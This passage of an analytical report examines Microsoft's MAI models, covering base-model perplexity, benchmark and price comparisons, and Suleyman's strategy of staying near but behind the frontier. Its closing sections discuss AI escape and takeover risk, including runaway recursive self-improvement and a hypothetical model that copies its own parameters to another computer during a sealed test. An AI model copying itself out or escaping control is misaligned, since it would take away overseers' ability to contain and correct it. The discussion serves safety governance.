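If the models are roughly equal and Suleyman is right about the computation, Microsoft's methods were about four times as efficient as those OpenAI used for its model. That would be impressive, but GPT-5.6 was already available in July, and Microsoft started pretraining MAI-Base-2 only in August. This therefore compares Microsoft's latest methods with older ones from OpenAI, which has since produced better base models.

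OpenAI's chart of scores ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap and notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. MAI-Base-2 is at least 0.019 behind any model that scores below 0.8. Even 0.019 is nearly a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about 0.08.

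OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data for measuring these small differences. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Mowshowitz, worries that the shape of the chart could be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. A small sample is less of a problem when every model predicts the same code, since an unusually difficult passage raises all the scores. A small sample could still reverse the order of two very close models, such as MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

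### Why a good base model may not become a good product

OpenAI's history offers a good reason not to judge a finished model by its base. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexities, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when version 4.0 of the index appeared. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

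The chart may understate what pretraining contributed in those years. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the scores don't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually has longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the newer models' scores could look worse than they should. But only a very large correction would explain the difference in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

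Microsoft has had a similar experience with MAI-Thinking-1, which lost to Kimi K2.6 despite its strong base model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate, based on models that anyone can download. It studies how reasoning models improved over time when their base models were equally good at prediction, as measured by log-perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the best open-weight models gained 10 points in a year, reasoning models whose base models had not improved would gain about 5.

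By that estimate, about half of recent progress did not require a better base model. The result was much the same whether Ivanov calculated log-perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to companies such as OpenAI, which do not release their models' parameters. If it does, Microsoft could match OpenAI's pretraining and still be well behind because of weaker post-training.

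The base model still matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says log-perplexity still tracks how good models seem in real use surprisingly well. He describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge, post-training as the way it gains access to that knowledge, and the harness as the software that lets it apply what it knows. A model cannot use a fact or technique it never learned, so a better base gives Microsoft's post-training team more to work with.

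However, log-perplexity does not show which abilities a model will have. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model could have the same log-perplexity even if one was better at rare programming languages and the other at common ones. The scores would not show whether either model could find a bug in a large program, admit not knowing an answer, or stay on task for several hours.

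### No finished model yet

MAI-Base-2 can't be fairly compared with GPT-5.6 Sol as a product until Microsoft turns it into a finished model. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced more releases, but none was known to use MAI-Base-2. After Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, the only reasoning model among the latest models on Microsoft AI's website was still MAI-Thinking-1, which is built on MAI-Base-1.

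MAI-Thinking-1 gives a rough idea of how long the work might take. Its pretraining data included web pages from September 2025, and Microsoft released it on 2 June 2026, so the company took at most about nine months from the start of the main pretraining run to release. At that pace, a reasoning model based on MAI-Base-2 would be ready by about May 2027.

Reasoning training may go faster this time, because Microsoft can train the new model on the old one's successful solutions instead of starting from scratch. But each practice answer will take more compute to generate, because MAI-Base-2 uses 2.3 times as many active parameters per token as MAI-Base-1. Reinforcement learning multiplies that increase, since the model has to attempt each problem many times.

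## How good are Microsoft's image, speech and coding models?

Microsoft's image models are among the best available, and the newest led an independent ranking for image editing in November 2026. Its coding models are much cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but weaker on some difficult work, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from Microsoft. Its transcription software makes few mistakes, but there is little outside evidence about its voice models.

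Microsoft released its latest seven models on 17 November, at its Ignite conference. They include an image model, a cybersecurity model and two coding models. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) also lists MAI Realtime 1, for live speech, and MAI Decision 1.1, for decision-making. Models with "Flash" in their names are smaller, cheaper versions.

| Kind | Model | Date (2026) | Best known result | Tester |
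|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | MAI-Transcribe-1 | April | 3.8% word error rate over 25 languages | Microsoft |
| Transcription | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | June | Third for accuracy | Artificial Analysis |
| Voice generation | MAI-Voice-2 | June | None known | – |
| Live speech | MAI Realtime 1 | November | None known | – |
| Images | MAI-Image-2 | April | Among the top three model families | Arena |
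| Images | MAI-Image-2.5 | June | Third for new images | Arena |
| Images | MAI-Image-2.6 | August | First for editing, second for new images | Artificial Analysis |
| Images | MAI Image 2.7 | November | First for editing | Artificial Analysis, cited by Microsoft |
| Coding | MAI-Code-1-Flash | June | Matched GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks after further training | Microsoft |
| Coding | MAI Code 2 | November | Averaged 63.2% on four tests, against 65.3% for Opus 5.5 | Microsoft |
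| Cybersecurity | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | November | Beat GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E | Microsoft |

### Images

Microsoft AI reported in June that MAI-Image-2.5 was third in Arena's ranking for generating pictures from text. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 ranked higher, according to TestingCatalog's *Microsoft readies new MAI voice and image models for Build 2026* (2026). DoNews reported in *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6文生图模型，Arena排名升至第二* (2026) that MAI-Image-2.6 reached second place in August with a rating of 1,336, which was 79 points higher than its predecessor's. On Arena's scale, a model with a 79-point lead wins about 61 percent of the votes between the two. MAI-Image-2.6 also came first for text inside pictures, such as the words on a poster, according to 钟's *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (2026).

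Microsoft has done even better at editing, in which a user supplies a picture and asks for a change, such as new lighting or a different shop sign. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026) quotes an Artificial Analysis post from 19 August that ranked MAI-Image-2.5-Pro first for editing but seventh for creating new pictures. Six days later, MAI-Image-2.6 was first for editing and second for new pictures, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026).

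OpenAI had retaken the lead by 27 October, when Microsoft released a preview of version 2.7. IT之家's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026) reported that the preview ranked second for editing with 1,193 points, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. By 16 November the finished MAI Image 2.7 was first with 1,215 points, 4 more than OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, according to Microsoft figures cited in 杨's *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场* (2026). On a chess-style scale, a model with a 4-point lead would win only about 50.6 percent of votes, so the two were effectively tied.

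The price difference matters more. Microsoft says MAI Image 2.7 costs about $35 per 1,000 images, roughly a fifth of the price of OpenAI's model, and the Flash version costs about $10. It also says the comparison depends on the settings and the task. At those prices, a company that edits 100,000 product photographs a month would pay Microsoft about $3,500 and OpenAI about $17,500 for work of nearly equal quality.

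### Speech

Microsoft's second transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, covers 43 languages, up from 25 in the first version. A slide presentation on Speaker Deck (2026) gives its word error rate on FLEURS as 4.86 percent, the lowest of any model as of July. The first version averaged 3.8 percent, but the added languages could account for the increase. The overall average would be 4.86 percent if the new model still averaged 3.8 percent in the original 25 languages and about 6.3 percent in the other 18.

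A meeting with interruptions and background noise can be much harder to transcribe than the sentences read aloud in FLEURS. Artificial Analysis, which uses different recordings, placed the model third. Microsoft can fairly say it is among the leaders in transcription, but customers should test the model on their own recordings. By November, Microsoft AI's website listed a successor, MAI-Transcribe-2.

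MAI-Voice-2 reads text aloud in 15 languages and can copy a voice from a short sample, according to the technology company Bismart. The MAI voice model recreated the voice of the poetry anthologist William Sieghart for a project called Ode Poetry. Microsoft AI praised its "beautiful prosody" (rhythm and intonation) but gave no score to support that. MAI-Voice-1's best-known result was for speed, which does not show whether listeners like the voice.

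MAI Realtime 1 is Microsoft's model for spoken conversation. A voice assistant can instead chain three models: one transcribes the question, a language model writes an answer, and a third reads it aloud. If they take 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 seconds to start producing output, the user waits 1.4 seconds for each reply. The transcript also leaves out the speaker's tone, so "great, another meeting" looks the same whether it is sincere or sarcastic. A model that works directly with sound can avoid some of the delay and use the tone, but no published test shows how well MAI Realtime 1 does either.

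### What "96 percent of Opus 5.5" means

Microsoft AI claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's performance for 5 percent of the price. "Quality" here means the average score on four benchmarks, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2*. The software engineer Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, lists the separate scores, in percent:

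| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | MAI Code 2 as a share of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 106% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 107% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 93% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 | 75% |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 | 97% |

Microsoft seems to have rounded 96.8 percent down to 96. The other figure, about 98 percent, is 63.2 divided by GPT-6.1 Sol's average of 64.1.

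The average combines two tests on which MAI Code 2 won with two on which it lost. It lost by only 4 points on FrontierCode. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this test scores a model's changes against a list of requirements and gives zero to a change that fails an essential one. MAI Code 2 lost by 14.4 points on SWE-Atlas, a test from the data company Scale AI. Its questions are about large working programs, such as mail servers, and a model can answer them only by running the software and following what happens across several files. Out of 100 such questions, MAI Code 2 would answer about 43 correctly and Opus 5.5 about 57, so a customer would get well below 96 percent of Opus 5.5's performance on this kind of work.

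The choice of tests also affects the percentage. If Microsoft had added a fifth test so easy that both models scored 100, MAI Code 2 would have risen from 96.8 to 97.7 percent of Opus 5.5 without getting better. Microsoft used some tests that others have since replaced with newer versions. The independent index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench and a version of FrontierCode 2.0.

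Microsoft also ran every model in its own programming tool, GitHub Copilot CLI. It had trained MAI-Code-1-Flash to work with GitHub Copilot, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), and probably did the same with its successors. Opus 5.5 might score higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, tests models in several tools. According to LLM Reference, Cognition's score for GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex was 50.2, slightly below Microsoft's 52.0 for MAI Code 2. That suggests Microsoft's model is competitive, but Cognition and Microsoft may have used different settings or tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that MAI Code 2 is better.

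Aleinikov wrote that Artificial Analysis had not listed MAI Code 2 by 19 November, which made programmers on the forum Hacker News cautious about Microsoft's claims.

Microsoft's headline comparisons leave out two recent models from rivals. On the day Microsoft released MAI Code 2, GitHub Copilot added GPT-6.2 Sol, which caught nearly twice as many real problems in code review as GPT-6.1 Sol in early testing, according to GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026). Eight days earlier, Anthropic had released a model more powerful than Opus 5.5, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

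In a blind comparison of user interfaces, 258 reviewers preferred MAI Code 2's work 64 percent of the time over that of GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* also quotes a developer of automated-driving software that trained Code 2 Flash further on the company's own past corrections. The tuned model produced a usable fix in 44 percent of cases where fixes from the leading models had needed human rework.

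That result covers only problems the other models had failed to fix, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose they fixed 80 of 100 problems. Code 2 Flash would then have solved about 9 of the remaining 20, but it might have failed on many of the 80. The result does support using it as a cheap second opinion.

### What a coding task costs

MAI Code 2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until 17 May 2027, when both prices double, according to Aleinikov. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports. Suppose a task needs a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, whichever model does it:

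| | Claude Opus 5.5 | MAI Code 2, promotional price | MAI Code 2, standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $4.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Output | $1.00 | $0.125 | $0.25 |
| Total | $5.00 | $0.625 | $1.25 |
| Share of Opus 5.5's cost | 100% | 12.5% | 25% |

Microsoft's figure of 5 percent is lower because it is based on the average cost per task in its tests, which was $0.309 for MAI Code 2 and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. MAI Code 2 probably used far fewer tokens. At the standard price, it would cost $0.618 per task, about 10 percent of the Opus figure.

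The end of the promotion matters more in the comparison with OpenAI. If MAI Code 2 at half price costs 40 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, it will cost about 80 percent as much at full price, and its average score is slightly lower. Unless Microsoft extends the discount or OpenAI raises its prices, MAI Code 2 will lose most of its price advantage in May 2027.

The bill also depends on caching. A coding agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for stored text. If 90 percent of the input in the example came from storage, Opus 5.5 would cost $1.58 instead of $5.00, before the fee for storing the text. Any caching discount on MAI Code 2 would lower its bill too, so buyers should compare bills for their own work.

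On Microsoft's average figures, a company that chooses MAI Code 2 saves about $6 per task but gets about 2 extra failures in every 100 tasks. The model is worth using unless each extra failure costs more than about $290 to repair. On work like SWE-Atlas, with 14.4 extra failures per 100 tasks, the limit falls to about $42, assuming the same saving per task, which is less than the cost of an hour of many programmers' time.

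*GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly recommends the cheaper GPT-6 Sol for routine work and Opus 5.5 for difficult changes and long unsupervised jobs. Microsoft doesn't claim that MAI Code 2 suits every task, and TrustList reports that the company has not yet tuned it for scientific research or for agents that work alone for very long periods. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for "Good Enough" Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's approach as a bet that programming teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than they need the best model for every job.

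MAI Code 2 Flash is for even simpler work, such as explaining code or making small corrections. Microsoft claims that it matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 65 percent of the price and scores 12 percent higher than Claude Haiku 5.5 at a fifth of the cost. These comparisons are more natural because the rivals are also small models.

### Cybersecurity

Microsoft's first security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, is part of the company's MDASH security system. Microsoft claims that the model's successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

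Such a large saving would let a company check its code after every change instead of a few times a year. But Microsoft compared a specialist model with a general one on a single test in the specialist's field, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already available. The CyberGymE2E results also don't show how much time a company's security staff would spend on false alarms in its own code.

### Where Microsoft uses the models

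The coding models have reached the most users through GitHub Copilot. Microsoft offered MAI-Code-1-Flash to individual programmers in early June and to businesses on 26 June (GitHub, *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026). In August it added MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which can also interpret images, at a list price 73 percent lower (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub (2026) announced in November that MAI Code 2 is available on Copilot's paid plans from Pro upwards, and MAI Code 2 Flash on those plans as well as the free and student ones. Business customers get both automatically unless their administrators have blocked the models. Programmers can still choose OpenAI's models from the same menu, so availability doesn't show how many people use Microsoft's.

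In June Microsoft was adding MAI-Transcribe-1.5 to Copilot, Teams, GitHub and Dynamics 365 Contact Centre, its customer service software. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that MAI-Image-2.5 was already in PowerPoint and would be added to OneDrive later. Excel uses a model that started as MAI-Code-1-Flash, and Copilot has used MAI-Voice-1 for spoken news summaries since 2025. Microsoft has also added MAI Voice 2 Flash to Azure Voice Live, which companies use to build telephone and voice assistants. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* gives the goal as "Microsoft products, powered by Microsoft models". By November Microsoft had made the most progress towards that goal in narrow tasks that a small or specialised model can do.

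### A family of models or a single one?

Suleyman called the June models a family and "a multimodal ecosystem". Together they cover text, images and audio, but a customer who needs all three has to combine several of them.

Suppose an employee photographs a hand-drawn poster and says, "Make it more cheerful, but keep the date." With a family of separate models, a transcription model turns the speech into text, and other software sends that text and the photograph to an image model. If the transcription model writes "keep the data", the image model can't check the recording. A single multimodal model would receive both the recording and the photograph, so it could use the date on the poster to work out what the employee said.

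A family of separate models is easier to improve than a single model that does everything, and often cheaper to run. Microsoft updated its image model several times between June and November without having to retrain its speech or coding models. A customer who only wants meeting transcripts doesn't have to pay for a model that can write software.

Microsoft has delivered its family of MAI models, some of which handle two kinds of data. The image models take both text and pictures, and the newer coding models can read a screenshot of a faulty web page. But MAI-Thinking-1, the general reasoning model, handles only text, and no released MAI model is known to work with text, images and audio together. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on images as well as text but has not yet turned it into a product.

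## Does Microsoft still aim for the absolute frontier?

Suleyman no longer says that Microsoft is aiming for the absolute frontier. Lichtenberg reports that Suleyman told Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference on 7 December 2026 that Microsoft was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind, because "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high". Press reports of the event do not mention the 2027 target, so he may not have meant to drop it. But Microsoft's best general-purpose model was probably about a year behind the leaders at the time, and a gap that long is hard to explain as a choice.

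### What he said, and when

In April 2025, Suleyman told CNBC that it was cheaper to let others go first and build models "three or six months behind". He called this playing "a very tight second", according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. At the time, Microsoft was still restricted by its contract with OpenAI and had little prospect of building the best general model anyway.

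He became more ambitious after the October 2025 agreement lifted those limits. On 6 November he said it would be "a good year or two" before the new superintelligence team produced frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. That meant between November 2026 and November 2027, consistent with the target he gave Bloomberg in April.

In the week of the Bloomberg interview, however, he said there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". He told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, that Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models both in its products and to help develop its own. Albergotti detected "a generous serving of cope", since a co-founder of DeepMind would surely rather lead, but agreed there was a market for slightly weaker models that ran more efficiently.

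In June, Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been "state of the art just a few months ago", and had the resources to "make sure that we do catch up". In another interview that month, he said Microsoft had to be able to "train our own models at the absolute frontier", according to eWeek.

By autumn Nadella was also arguing for second place. In an October interview he called the leading laboratories "magical businesses" but said AI was "not an industry where your initial success means anything" (Neely, 2026, *The case for coming second (Semafor)*). He later told the DealBook conference that three to six months behind was a good place to be (快科技, 2026, *AI竞赛还有这种打法！微软AI掌门人：我们就是故意落后的*). Suleyman's standard of two or three months behind is therefore stricter than Nadella's.

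财联社 reports that Suleyman said in December that experiments aimed at keeping a technical lead were a poor use of Microsoft's computing power. Some employees work on them, but most of the effort goes into training larger models, because he believes adding computation still improves AI quickly enough. He added that customers can already get the leading models through Microsoft.

### Two or three months behind what?

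A lag in months is the time between the leader first reaching a score on a test and the follower matching it. If OpenAI releases a model that scores 80 in March and Microsoft releases one that scores 80 in June, Microsoft is three months behind on the day of release. The lag then grows by a month every month until Microsoft releases a better model. The lag also depends on the test and on whether it includes models that customers cannot yet use.

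In early December, MAI-Thinking-1 was still Microsoft's most capable general-purpose model on the market. The table compares the scores Microsoft published for it in June with those OpenAI published for two older models. Another developer may have reached these scores before OpenAI, so each lag is a minimum.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Older OpenAI model | Lag at June announcement | Lag on 7 December 2026 |
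|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2% | GPT-5, August 2025: 85.7% | Nearly 10 months | 16 months |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.5% | GPT-5, August 2025: 74.9% | Nearly 10 months | 16 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder fixes) | 52.8% | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 55.6% | Nearly 6 months | Nearly 12 months |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0% | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 100% | Nearly 6 months | Nearly 12 months |

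The companies ran these tests themselves, and their methods may have differed. An independent index also suggests a long lag, though less directly. On version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the top score rose from 51 in January 2026 to 61 at the end of May, or about two points a month. At that pace, a model two or three months behind would trail the leader by four to six points.

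On version 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores four points below the top model on Microsoft's cloud. If the top score on version 5 is rising at a similar pace, a Microsoft model as close to the frontier as Suleyman says would be about as good as Sonnet 5.5. MAI-Thinking-1 has no known score on that version, but in Microsoft's own tests it roughly matched the older Sonnet 4.6, from February.

The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 partly supports what Suleyman said in June. MAI-Thinking-1 came out less than four months after Sonnet 4.6, so "a few months" was fair for the tasks on which the two were level, but it understated the gap in science and unsupervised programming.

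Lichtenberg's report does not identify the models or tests Suleyman had in mind in December. Suleyman's estimate fits Microsoft's newest coding and image models better. MAI-Base-2 also gives it some support. That model roughly matched the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting code, and Microsoft announced it about three months after GPT-5.6 became available. But MAI-Base-2 was not a finished product, and OpenAI must have completed its base model well before July.

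If Suleyman was counting the unreleased MAI-Base-2, the fair comparison is with other laboratories' unreleased models. OpenAI's chart of prediction scores includes an internal model that does better than GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. Developers usually spend months on post-training and safety tests before a release, so the best public model is normally older than the best model in existence. Outsiders cannot measure the gap to these unreleased models in months, because laboratories rarely disclose when they finished a model or how well it performs.

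### How much intelligence is a task worth?

Nadella argues that most customers would gain little from a model at the frontier. His essay *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), published the day before Suleyman spoke, distinguishes building the most capable AI from getting the most value out of AI for its cost. He borrows from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that a buyer should keep looking for a better price only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of another search. Nadella thinks companies should likewise pay for a more capable model only if the improvement is worth more than the extra cost.

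Suppose a small model processes insurance claims for 2 cents each and gets 97 percent right, while a frontier model costs 40 cents per claim and gets 99 percent right. Per hundred claims, the frontier model costs an extra $38 and prevents two errors, so it is worth using only if an error costs more than $19 to fix. The small model may be the better choice for a routine form, but the frontier model is worth its higher price for a contract on which a mistake could cost thousands of dollars.

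Nadella's example is a system that Microsoft helped the consumer-goods company Unilever build to process trade claims. The team started with a frontier model, used it to create a test and collect records of the work, and then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well as the frontier model for a fraction of the cost. He also recommends "decision engines", which choose from a fixed list of options in milliseconds and can determine whether a job needs a language model.

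This is a good argument for using smaller models, but a weaker one for Microsoft training its own general model. Unilever's savings came from open-weight models. Nadella also tells companies to start with the most capable model they have and to send difficult cases to frontier models afterwards. His method works only if somebody keeps building frontier models, even if most of the work later moves to cheaper ones.

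Nadella also points to GitHub Copilot Fusion, which combines several models and had just taken first place in Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. He credits the system as a whole, so the result shows that Microsoft can build a leading product without having the best model, but not that an MAI model has reached the frontier. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, finds Nadella's argument strong but convenient for the company that sells Copilot.

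### What a follower saves

A developer that waits can reach the same performance with less computation because training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that waits three months needs about 77 percent as much computation (2^(−3/8)).

Training MAI-Base-2 used chip time that Microsoft could have rented out for roughly $58 million. The same result would have taken about $75 million of chip time with the methods of three months earlier. The $17 million saving is tiny next to the $45 billion Microsoft spends on capital projects each quarter, so cheaper final runs cannot be the main reason to stay behind the frontier.

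The bigger saving comes from avoiding failed research. Suppose a laboratory tests ten ideas at $50 million each and only one works. It has spent $500 million, while a follower that knows which idea worked can spend $50 million. However, laboratories keep many of these results secret, so a follower may have to repeat some of the failures.

If Microsoft still has the access to OpenAI's research methods that the October 2025 contract gave it, it has an unusual advantage because it can learn from experiments that OpenAI paid for. This is the cheapest way to follow OpenAI, but using those methods could also make the contract's compute thresholds apply, which might stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI.

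Staying behind also frees chips for other work, such as running Copilot, that would otherwise be used for experiments that might put Microsoft ahead for a few weeks. Nadella said in June that capacity was so scarce that Microsoft had refused to sell raw chip capacity to new AI laboratories for "easy money", according to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈：过度依赖OpenAI曾让公司陷入被动，软件“未死”但传统SaaS已到转折点*.

### What a follower gives up

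A company that trails the frontier can't charge for having the best model, and it loses customers whose work only the best model can do unless it can sell them another company's model, as Microsoft can. Microsoft also uses other companies' preview models in its own development, so its researchers don't have to wait for an MAI model to become equally good. Without access to other companies' models, a three-month lag would hurt Microsoft far more, because its programmers would have weaker tools and its customers would have a reason to leave Azure.

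Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models but has to pay Anthropic when it uses Claude. Following the frontier rather than leading it is therefore cheaper for Microsoft when OpenAI has the best model than when Anthropic does. In late 2026, an Anthropic model led the ranking of models on Microsoft's cloud.

Neely warns that if one laboratory pulls decisively ahead, companies that depend on other firms' models will have a weak bargaining position. The leader could raise its prices or keep its strongest models for its own products. Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes this less likely because Microsoft can threaten to switch suppliers, but that threat would lose its force if the leader's rivals could no longer keep up.

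Nadella told the All-In podcast in September that a company should use many models and stay independent of each one, according to 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*. By his test, a company depends too much on a model if its results collapse when it replaces that model. Microsoft could probably pass this test in many products if it replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. It would have much more trouble replacing both with MAI models, given that OpenAI's were still powering most of its AI features in June.

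### Did the goal change?

The case that Suleyman has abandoned the goal rests on two of his statements. In April he said Microsoft "must deliver the absolute frontier", and in December he said it was avoiding the frontier because of the cost. If Microsoft kept to the December policy of staying two or three months behind throughout 2027, it would miss the April target even if everything went to plan.

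There is also good evidence that he has only refined it. He praised being second and promised to reach the frontier in the same week of April 2026, so he evidently saw no conflict between them. He may mean that Microsoft should be able to train a model as good as the best, without paying to be first every time. That would fit his long-standing aim of self-sufficiency, which he called "absolutely mission-critical" in 2025. He also still expects Microsoft to train models with 1,000 times as much computation, which suggests that the company has not given up on competing.

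But "deliberately" sounds at least partly like an explanation after the fact. He gave almost the same justification in April 2025, when a contract was holding Microsoft back. In April 2026 he said Microsoft lacked the computing power for the largest models, and in June he promised to catch up. Microsoft has not yet shown that it could build a general-purpose model less than three months behind the frontier, so the gap may not have been a choice.

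The shortage of computing power was partly Microsoft's choice. Training clusters take up so little of its capital spending that it could have planned a larger one if Nadella, who decided how much computing power Suleyman's team got, had put research ahead of customers. The team's late start and inexperience in post-training added to the delay. Suleyman has probably lowered his aim from leading to staying close, but Microsoft's general-purpose models are not yet as close as he says.

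## How does the goal fit Suleyman's safety commitments?

Suleyman has promised to put safety ahead of capability, and keeping that promise could stop Microsoft from reaching the frontier even if it had the chips and the skill. When he announced the superintelligence team in November 2025, he told Albergotti that to "accelerate at all costs" would be "a crazy suicide mission" (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). A month later he pledged to stop work on any system that might escape human control. Microsoft has since drafted rules for how its models should behave, but the pledge remains vague.

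### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes very advanced AI that works on particular problems under human control, rather than an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". His examples are a personal AI companion, medical diagnosis and cheap clean energy. He insists that developers should avoid harm first and then accelerate.

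The medical example is the most developed. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85 percent of the difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors managed about 20 percent at most. He argues that a series of specialised systems would be easier to control than one that beats people at everything. This is plausible, since a program that diagnoses patients doesn't need to write software or send emails. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs language models, so it depends on a good general model. The target Suleyman gave Bloomberg five months later was for general models, which customers can use for almost anything.

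Suleyman's essay separates containment (securing and controlling an AI system) from alignment, which here means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He writes that a system that keeps improving itself would need both "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how developers could guarantee that.

Suleyman is pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) anyway. "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should," he told Axios on the day the essay came out. RSI means using AI to build better AI. One model might write better training software, and the model trained with that software would be even better at writing the next version. If the steps took eight months, then four, two and one, people would have less and less time to check each model before its successor arrived. In the same interview, Suleyman called himself and his colleagues "accelerationists",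 though he said progress needed constraints.

### What would trigger the pledge?

In December 2025 Suleyman said Microsoft would not continue to develop "a system that has the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He thought everyone should agree with this but called it "kind of a novel position in the industry".

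The word "potential" makes Suleyman's pledge hard to interpret. If nobody knows how to guarantee control of a self-improving system, as he argues in his essay, then every such system has the potential to run away, and Microsoft should already have stopped pursuing one. He evidently means something narrower, perhaps that Microsoft would stop if it found signs of danger in a particular model. A usable pledge would describe those signs in advance. For example, Microsoft could promise to stop training if a model in a sealed test tried to copy its own parameters to another computer, and not to resume until outside experts had found the cause.

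The pledge as reported also does not specify who would decide. Suleyman asks in his essay who should judge whether people are about to lose control, but does not answer. He runs the team, and Nadella decides how much computing power it gets. Both would be judging a project on which they had spent heavily and staked their reputations, probably with incomplete evidence and while competitors carried on.

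Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 is probably the closest thing the company has to a rule for stopping. It commits Microsoft to pausing development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework covers help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, the last of which is close to what Suleyman means by running away. But Microsoft wrote the framework ten months before his pledge, and it binds the company much less than a law would because Microsoft applies it to itself and can change it.

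Microsoft's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, also apply to the models it develops. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company rewrote the standard and strengthened its pre-release reviews. The new version separates developers' duties from deployers' and requires extra safeguards for riskier uses, according to the web edition of the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. But a pre-release review may come too late for the danger Suleyman described, because a model that can escape human control might do so during training or testing.

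### A code of conduct for MAI models

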